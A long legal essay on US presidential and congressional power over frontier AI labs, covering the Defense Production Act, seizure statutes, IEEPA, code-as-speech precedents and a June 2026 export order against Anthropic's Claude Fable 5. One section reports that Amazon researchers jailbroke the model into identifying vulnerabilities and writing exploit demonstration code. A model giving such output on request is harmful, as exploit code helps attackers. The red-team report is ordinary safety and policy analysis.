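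Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, after President Trump formally determined that natural gas capacity was critical to defense operations. But that money came under a separate part of the Defense Production Act, which pays companies to expand production. The recipients wanted the money, so the pipeline is weak evidence of what the government can force an unwilling company to do.

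An order requiring a lab that already sells access to a model to serve the Pentagon first would be close to the ordinary use of the Defense Production Act. It is unsettled whether the president can demand a product the lab does not sell, such as a model retrained for targeting. The act covers any person the president finds "capable" of performing the order, which might include a lab that could build such a model but never has. In March 2020, Trump used the act to order General Motors, which had never made ventilators, to accept contracts for them. But GM was already preparing to produce them with a partner, and nobody tested the order in court.

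The Commerce Department's regulations favor the companies. A supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or for one it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the previous two years. Labs often use a model internally before releasing it, and the second exception might protect such a model. But the department wrote these exceptions and can amend them, so they are weaker protection than the statute.

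The regulations let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A lab would argue that its standard ban on certain uses is one of those terms. The government would answer that the phrase covers only prices, credit and delivery, and that a company cannot use its own contract to avoid a national defense statute. This disagreement was part of the dispute behind Hegseth's February 2026 threat to Anthropic.

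The allocation power could bring a president closer to a monopoly than the priority power could. An order could direct every advanced chip in the country, and the data centers that house them, to the federal project. Private labs would keep their legal right to train frontier models but would have no advanced chips to train them on. Officials used allocation during the Korean War to ration steel, copper and aluminum among manufacturers. Before controlling the general civilian distribution of a material, the act requires the president to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A proposed renewal text in Congress would also limit such control to one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days.

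None of these powers transfers ownership of a company's shares or model weights. Even on the broadest reading, the act would only let the president command a lab's output and divert its supplies.

The Defense Production Act may also not be available for long, because Congress has to keep renewing it. It lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending law moved the expiration date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law on September 2 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

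As of December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force but will expire in less than a week unless Congress renews it again. A pending House bill would extend it by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. If the act lapses, the priority and allocation powers will end, but a few permanent sections will stay in force, including the one that lets the government review foreign investments.

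### The seizure power that Truman ignored

One of the two statutes that Black mentioned is still in force and has no expiration date. It began as section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 and is now 50 U.S.C. 3816 (*Utilization of industry* in the 2019 U.S. Code). In January 1991, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed just before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used section 18 and other old statutes to keep military orders moving.

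The section lets the president place an order with a company that runs a plant, mine "or other facility" capable of producing what the government needs. The company must put that order ahead of all others. If it refuses, or fails to deliver the right goods on time, the president may take immediate possession of the facility and have a government agency operate it. The government must pay fair compensation for the goods or, if it takes the facility, a fair rent. Truman chose not to use the section, even though a separate clause on steel producers carries up to three years in prison for executives who refuse.

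A data center could well count as a facility, but the government would have more trouble showing that access to a model counts as "articles or materials". Access over a network is a service, and the section, unlike the Defense Production Act, does not mention services. The government could instead order a copy of the weights and argue that a file is an article. Congress must also have authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or for the Atomic Energy Commission, which no longer exists. A general appropriation for government AI might not qualify, though funds for a specifically military model might.

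PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry* explains that orders worth more than $25 million require written notice to the armed services committees and a 60-day wait, counted while Congress is in session. Almost any order for a frontier model would exceed that amount. The law also lets either house block an order by resolution, but the Supreme Court held such one-house vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

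The section therefore lets the president seize facilities, but this power is not suited to a merger. A lab that fills the government's order keeps its facilities. If it refuses, the government may run the facility to produce what it ordered, but the section does not transfer the company to the government or stop anyone else from training models.

Another statute, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, omits the requirement that Congress has authorized the purchase exclusively for the military. It lets the president order products a company usually makes or could make, and seize certain plants if their owners refuse. But it applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". Competition with China over AI would meet that condition only on a very loose reading, though a crisis over Taiwan might meet it.

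### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. After declaring a national emergency, the president can block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of transactions. IEEPA is the legal basis for most American sanctions.

In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought that emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. The Supreme Court has since read the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 more narrowly than the president had. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the government argued that the act's power to "regulate" imports included a power to put tariffs on them. The Court rejected this argument 6–3, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts. The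 act lists many powers but does not mention tariffs or duties, and in almost fifty years no earlier president had used it to impose them.

The labs could make the same argument about a merger. The act has no provision for combining American companies, and no president has used it that way. Its property powers also apply only where a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Courts have interpreted "interest" broadly, and some labs have foreign investors, so the government could claim that a Gulf fund's stake brings the whole lab within the act. The president could then freeze transactions or forbid certain dealings, but the act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign persons, organizations or countries involved in them.

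The president also cannot use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block restrictions on TikTok. A lab would argue that the exception covers its research papers and perhaps its model weights. After the tariff ruling, the president can still use the act to cut off foreign customers and investors, and export controls under a separate statute can limit who receives a model, but neither power turns a private American lab into a federal one.

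### Clear words for large measures

A president who relied on any of these statutes would also have to satisfy the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress. Courts will not accept a merely plausible reading of a statute, and they are especially suspicious when officials find a sweeping new power in an old law or when Congress has considered granting that power and declined.

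In 2022 the Court used this approach to block a rule requiring vaccination or testing for about 84 million workers. A year later it rejected a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt, although the statute let the education secretary "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency. An order merging the frontier labs under the Defense Production Act would be harder to defend than either. The act contains the word "allocate," but no president has used it to combine the leading companies in an industry, and Congress let the power to take property expire. An order that only gave the Pentagon priority access to an existing model would probably not raise a major question.

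Some judges think the doctrine should have an exception for national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued for one in a 2025 opinion and again in his tariff dissent, which Justices Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, as the National Agricultural Law Center notes. He says the doctrine assumes that Congress does not usually grant enormous powers in vague words. In security and foreign affairs, however, he thinks Congress deliberately gives the president room to act because it cannot predict every threat. Presidents also have their own constitutional powers in those fields.

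That is a reasonable account of some statutes, but it does not fit a seizure of American companies well. The president's independent powers are strongest abroad and on the battlefield, and in *Youngstown* the Supreme Court refused to extend them to steel mills at home during a war. An exception would also be easy to abuse. If a formal finding can make a gas pipeline a matter of national defense, a president could use one to escape the doctrine.

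The tariff case did not settle whether the major questions doctrine has an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) emphasizes that six justices agreed that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. But only Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine, and they rejected such an exception. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A president defending an AI order could start with three dissenters sympathetic to an exception and would need two more votes. The exception would only excuse the government from pointing to especially clear statutory language. The president would still need a statute that, read normally, allows the merger, and the Defense Production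 Act has not let presidents requisition property since 1953.

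## Bernstein v. Department of Justice and whether code and model weights are speech

A statute that clearly ordered a federal monopoly would settle the question of the president's authority, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Labs and researchers would argue that training code, model weights or training itself is speech. The argument dates to 1992, when a graduate student wanted to publish an encryption program and the State Department classified it as a munition.

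### Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and wrote it out as two short C programs. Snuffle was partly a protest against export rules that controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a scrambled string that nobody can practically reverse. Bernstein built Snuffle around a hash function to show that the distinction was absurd.

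In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle. The rules counted disclosure to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, so a license requirement could reach journals, conferences and online discussion groups. The department answered that Snuffle was a defense article and that he needed a license. He asked again about five separate items, including the paper, and got the same answer for each. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department wrote that its decision did not cover the paper after all.

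The government asked Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the case, arguing that source code, the human-written text of a program, is conduct and not speech. She refused in April 1996. Her decision, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, was the first to treat source code as speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

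Patel saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. She reasoned that code could be useful and still be speech, as recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are. She suggested that object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is also a language, and compared it to a player piano roll, which directs the instrument rather than a musician. Over the next 16 months she twice held the licensing rules unconstitutional, the second time after President Bill Clinton moved licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

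### What the Ninth Circuit held and left open

The government appealed and lost, 2–1, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion was narrower than Patel's. She reasoned that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until a compiler translates it into object code. Cryptographers had told the court that they exchange ideas in source code, much as mathematicians use equations, and Fletcher concluded that source code used in that way was expression.

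The government replied that its rules targeted only what the code could do. Fletcher answered that code does not lose First Amendment protection because it has some functionality. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give officials unlimited power to license speech. Chatbots now follow typed instructions in plain English, which is roughly what she had in mind.

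Bernstein won because of how the licensing system worked. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave them no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide, but that deadline no longer applied if they referred the application to the president, and no court could review the final decision. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, a licensing scheme for speech must have a short deadline and prompt review by a judge. The encryption rules had neither, so they were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

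The Ninth Circuit declined to give an opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had submitted evidence about how cryptographers used it. Fletcher added that much software is surely not expressive. She also left undecided whether the rules should face strict or intermediate scrutiny. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson accepted that academics like Bernstein sometimes use source code to express ideas. But he thought its basic function was to control computers, so he would not have let Bernstein challenge the whole licensing scheme.

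The opinion binds no court today. On September 30, 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on publishing encryption source code, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer said that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules, according to Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). Patel ruled against him in 2003 because he had not shown the kind of threatened injury that gives a person standing to sue.

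The best-known "code is speech" case ended without a final ruling on that question. Other judges can still adopt Fletcher's reasoning, and several have, but a lab could not cite her opinion as binding law even in California, where most frontier labs are headquartered.

### Encryption, DVDs and printed guns

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. Under the court's reasoning, a program's practical function matters only when a court decides how much regulation to allow. The Sixth Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny for that decision and sent the case back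 without deciding whether the rules satisfied that standard.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that decrypted DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted it online, and film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit considered who was communicating with whom. As the Third Circuit summarizes the decision, a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech. What a program communicates to an ordinary user may be speech, depending on whether it engages the user's mind. Code that one programmer shows another is speech, and the Second Circuit included object code in this category. Corley still lost, because the ban targeted the program's ability to decrypt DVDs rather than any information it conveyed to a reader, and so passed intermediate scrutiny.

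The newest appellate decision is less protective of code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed manufacturers. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit rejected that argument. Anyone seeking First Amendment protection for code must show that the particular use the law burdens communicates ideas. Judges should consider whether it is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. Purely functional code gets no protection. The court rejected the comparison with musical scores because a score has no purely functional use. It preferred to compare code with navigational charts, which courts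 have treated more like a compass than a book.

Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain in its complaint what its files were or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. The court therefore never decided whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interprets the ruling as good news for technology companies because it confirms that some code is protected. The ruling does confirm this, but under *Junger* a company with source code would not have had to prove anything about how the code was used.

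The company has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that the Third Circuit openly split from the Sixth, and that a program's function should affect only how strictly a court reviews a law, not whether the First Amendment applies. They note that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within about two weeks.

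New Jersey declined to respond to the petition, but in September the Court asked it to, which usually means that at least one justice wants to consider the case more closely. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows no decision yet on whether to hear the case. The petition also raises a dispute over whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey. The justices could take the case to resolve only that dispute, or refuse it because the complaint said so little about the files.

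For now, the law depends on where a researcher is. One who posts training code in Ohio can rely on *Junger*, but one in New Jersey or Pennsylvania would have to show that other people read the code and learn from it. That should be easy for ordinary research code and is much harder for model weights.

### Can a list of numbers be speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares the source code for a toy model with the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, while the weights are a list of numbers that even an expert cannot read. A real model has billions of these numbers. Weights are mainly used to tell a machine how to perform inference, which means running the model on an input. Under *Corley*, this use would be communication with a computer, which is never speech.

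Rozenshtein argues that a set of weights does not become speech just because a researcher can learn a great deal from it. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it over and let the other person take it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. If conveying information about itself were enough to make an object speech, the First Amendment would cover almost any object.

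Paradis (2024) makes the best case on the other side in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He separates the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions, from the weights, which he considers data. In a language model, those data encode a huge body of human writing that people at the lab selected and arranged, and courts have long protected that kind of editorial work. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is expressive, even when a platform uses algorithms to do it. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

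He argues that weights can be protected even though nobody can read them. The First Amendment protects the music on a compact disc and the messages in a fiber-optic cable, although nobody can read the pits or pulses that encode them. He limits his argument to language models. A protein-folding model would get only whatever protection scientific data gets.

The compact disc comparison is weaker than it looks because a disc plays back a song somebody recorded, while a model produces text that nobody at the lab wrote or chose, including answers that contradict each other. Paradis admits that language models do not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does, but argues that existing law does not require them to. *Moody* leaves room for doubt on this point. Blackman and Flores quote Justice Barrett's separate opinion in the case, in which she wrote that an algorithm may simply carry out a human's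 expressive choice. In the same opinion, she asked whether a company that leaves the decision to an AI tool has made an expressive choice at all.

Paradis is more persuasive about the curation of training data than about the weights themselves. An act of Congress that forbade labs to train models on criticism of the government would regulate an editorial choice, and so would an order to change a model's views. A limit on computing power, however, would leave a lab free to choose its data. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms but not weights, and that seems the more likely outcome.

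Weights might be protected even if they are not speech. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban a video game just because its object code is not speech, since the ban would burden the people who play it. Limits on weights might similarly burden people who use models to write, learn and argue. He answers that most people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini over the internet and don't need a copy of the weights. That is a good answer as long as private companies offer the service. Under a federal monopoly, none could offer a frontier model, so the answer would fail unless the government provided access itself.

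Courts have barely begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's words were speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The ruling is preliminary and comes from one trial judge, but it suggests that users may have a better First Amendment claim than labs.

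### How far the TikTok case helps the government

A law can burden speech and still be constitutional. The government's most useful recent precedent for this is *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had banned TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, from US app stores unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent.

In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It found the law content-neutral because Congress's aim of stopping China from collecting data on Americans was unrelated to anyone's message. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and it gave substantial deference to Congress's predictions. Even if China had not yet obtained the data through ByteDance, Congress could reasonably infer that it might. Congress also did not have to choose the least restrictive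 measure that would work.

Government lawyers would quote all of this in defense of an AI monopoly, since the case for one also rests on predictions about harm that may not have happened yet. But the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at a different speaker would need its own analysis. TikTok was under a foreign adversary's control, and it could keep operating under a new owner. An American lab isn't under such control, and a monopoly would leave it no way to keep training frontier models.

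### A ban on large training runs

A law that bars anyone outside the federal project from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power mainly regulates conduct, because it restricts what people do with chips and electricity. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit contrasted the encryption rules with a building permit law, an example it took from an earlier Supreme Court case. A newspaper needs a permit to build a printing plant, but that does not make the permit system a form of censorship. A computing threshold looks more like the building permit law than the encryption rules.

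The labs would cite a different newspaper case, from 1983, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large purchases of ink and paper because it singled out the press. A special burden on ink can burden speech even though ink is not itself speech. This argument would be strongest if Congress wrote the ban to cover only language models, and weaker against a computing threshold that also covered weather simulations and protein models. Drafters therefore have a constitutional reason to define the ban by computing power alone, although it would then also cover scientific work that nobody considers dangerous.

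If a court considered training not expressive, it would require only a rational basis for the ban and uphold it. If it considered training partly expressive, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card.

Preventing the theft or misuse of a dangerous model is clearly an important interest. The monopoly is more vulnerable to the objection that it burdens more speech than necessary. Labs would say that inspections, security standards or licenses would deal with the danger while letting them continue. After *TikTok*, a court would probably accept Congress's judgment that frontier models are dangerous. It might be less willing to accept that no private lab could ever handle one safely, especially if the federal project hired the same people to do the same work. But a ban supported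 by a solid record would probably survive, because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny, under which that record would have to show why licensing could not work.

### A ban on releasing weights

Publishing a file looks more like speech than running a data center does, but the result would depend on who publishes it and why. Under the Third Circuit's test, a company that posts weights so that customers can run a model is distributing a product. A university that posts them so that other researchers can study what the model has learned has a better claim to protection. Those researchers are specialists who analyze the weights with software and publish what they find, which is close to the exchange between programmers that *Corley* protects. Rozenshtein would still compare the weights to a padlock.

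Even the university would probably get only intermediate scrutiny, the standard under which Corley lost. The government would argue that nobody can recall weights once they are online and that a foreign military could download them as easily as a student could. *TikTok* helps the government more here than with the other two bans, because in both cases the danger involves a foreign adversary obtaining something Congress wants to keep from it.

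Under *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court case Fletcher relied on most, a government that may ban a manner of speaking outright still may not give an official unlimited discretion over who can use it. So if weights count as speech, a flat ban on releasing the weights of large models would be constitutionally safer than a rule allowing release whenever an agency finds it consistent with national security, because the agency could use that discretion to favor its friends over its critics. If Congress wanted exceptions, it would need to write specific criteria, set deadlines and let applicants go to court.

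### A ban on publishing training code

People write training code, and researchers often learn from one another's code. *Junger* would protect it automatically, and even the Third Circuit's test should cover code posted alongside a paper. A ban on publishing training code would regulate speech, though when it runs on a cluster of chips, the same code would be an instruction to a machine.

If the government said it cared only about what the code can do, a court following *Junger* or *Corley* would use intermediate scrutiny. The government's claim would be hard to maintain if the ban also covered papers or explanations in English. Fletcher considered Bernstein's plain-English instructions even closer to the center of the First Amendment than his programs. She also wrote that government efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as opposed to encryption products, "strike deep into the heartland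 of the First Amendment." A ban aimed at ideas about training would face strict scrutiny, and an order to keep research secret before publication would face the even heavier presumption against prior restraints.

*TikTok* offers the government little help in defending a ban on publishing code, because the TikTok law left users free to post the same videos elsewhere. A better precedent for the government is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups in peaceful skills, such as petitioning the United Nations. The Court deferred to officials on the danger even though it reviewed the law strictly. But that law covered only work done for or in coordination with listed groups, while a ban on publishing code would also stop people from publishing it independently.

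The government might not need this ban to maintain a monopoly. If Congress can stop private parties from running the largest training jobs, published code does little to weaken the monopoly at home, although it could still help a foreign rival. Commercial labs mostly keep their training code secret already, so the ban would mainly burden universities and open-source developers, who would be sympathetic plaintiffs.

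### The government as the only developer

Each of these bans might survive review on its own, yet together they could leave the government as the only developer of a technology that many people use to find information and write. Courts have not settled whether such a monopoly is itself a speech harm. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court wrote that the First Amendment does not allow "monopolization" of the marketplace of ideas, "whether it be by the Government itself" or by a private licensee. But the Court wrote this while upholding a regulation of broadcasters, and did not use it to strike anything down.

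A dispute over cable television is a closer analogy. Los Angeles allowed only one cable company in each area, and a rival sued. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the rival had a First Amendment claim that the city had to answer, and lower courts later struck down the one-company rule. The labs would argue that allowing only one AI developer in the whole country is worse, particularly if that developer is the government. The government would answer that a cable company obviously transmits speech and that a lab might not.

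The government also has a strong argument that owning labs does not itself restrict speech. It may speak for itself and promote its own views, and buying a lab does not silence people who remain free to start another. In *TikTok*, the Court noted that the challengers had found no case in which it had treated control of a corporation as expressive activity. On this view, only the ban on private training could burden speech, and even under the ban people could still write, publish and use smaller private models.

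That last point would matter less as the federal model pulled further ahead of the legal alternatives. If it were much better than all of them, officials could influence what millions of people read by deciding what it would discuss. Paradis describes how this works in China, where the authorities review models' training data and answers, and developers keep lists of sensitive terms, including "Winnie the Pooh." An American agency that trained its own model could argue that it was only choosing its own words. The rule against favoring one viewpoint restrains the government when it regulates private speakers, but it applies much less clearly when the government itself speaks.

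A court would probably not strike down a monopoly on this ground alone. It would more likely weigh the lost choice when deciding whether the ban burdens more speech than necessary. Congress could improve the monopoly's chances in court by guaranteeing public access to the federal model and letting private companies adapt it under their own editorial rules. The arrangement would then resemble the postal monopoly, in which the government delivers letters that other people write.

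## The June 2026 export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's newest models off the market. Daniel Bernstein had fought the same kind of rule when it was applied to encryption. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and no judge ruled on the order while it was in force.

### Three days on the market

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, particularly in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to find and fix weaknesses in software.

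Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their findings reached the government.

The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and later reported that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company had an interest in that result,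 but its position has some outside support. The R Street Institute quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI".

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. A customer later alleged in a lawsuit that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

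Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it said it disagreed with the order but would obey it by turning off both models for all customers. The models were offline by midnight. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing them, was among those who lost access.

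### How access came back

Anthropic and the government then negotiated for two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 stayed offline. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, nearly 19 days after shutting it down. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organizations, while talks about other partners continued.

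In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for government testing. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

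### From a letter to an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this by publishing rules about particular items and destinations. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

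Lutnick's June 12 letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that allows such letters when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

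Neither ground fits the order neatly. The regulation concerns specific countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. On June 18, two House members from each party asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires for emerging technologies, and what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

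The department reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. A company that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, for example, has exported them to India. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners under this rule.

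Under this theory, Fable is controlled technology, and letting someone use it releases that technology. If the user is a foreigner, the release is an export, and the bureau can require a license for it. Lawyers have long accepted the deemed-export rule, but treating a model as controlled technology is new. A rule from the last weeks of the Biden administration did put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Most of the legal criticism concerns the claim that letting someone use a model releases the technology.

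### Why an answer may not be a release

Fable's users receive text, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on servers that Anthropic controls. When the bureau revised its definitions in 2016, it said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the bureau's website.

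The House seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled American technology. It would have had little reason to pass the bill if the department already had that power.

The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some of them work directly with the weights, and Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. He also points out that barring these employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

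Rozenshtein raises another possibility, which avoids the question of whether using a model releases it. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. If Fable gave a foreign user working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, the answer might itself be technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but not particular outputs or controlled items. It would also be easier to use this theory to justify blocking dangerous answers than to justify blocking a foreigner who wants help with a cover letter. To defend the total ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the company disputes.

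### Copying a model by questioning it

The government's best reply is that people can copy much of a model without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, they send the model a huge number of prompts and train a second model to imitate its answers, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs do this to its models. On this view, a foreign lab that can query Fable without limit is gradually acquiring the technology.

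The government may have issued the order partly because of concerns about China. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill or reverse-engineer it. But the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

The existing rules give the distillation argument little support. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation with reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled programmer can, with enough effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that risk does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one. The argument also supports limits on mass querying much better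 than a ban on one Canadian programmer's questions. Still, the danger is real enough that Congress could reasonably extend export law to cover remote access.

### A customer sues

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

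Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency powers act known as IEEPA, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Its main statutory argument was that giving someone access to a model over the internet does not release the model.

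Legion also invoked IEEPA's exception for "informational materials", which plausibly covers a model's written answers. But Lutnick had cited the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exception, so the argument would have mattered most if the government had turned to IEEPA to defend the order. The export regulations do exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Anthropic could plausibly have used that exemption.

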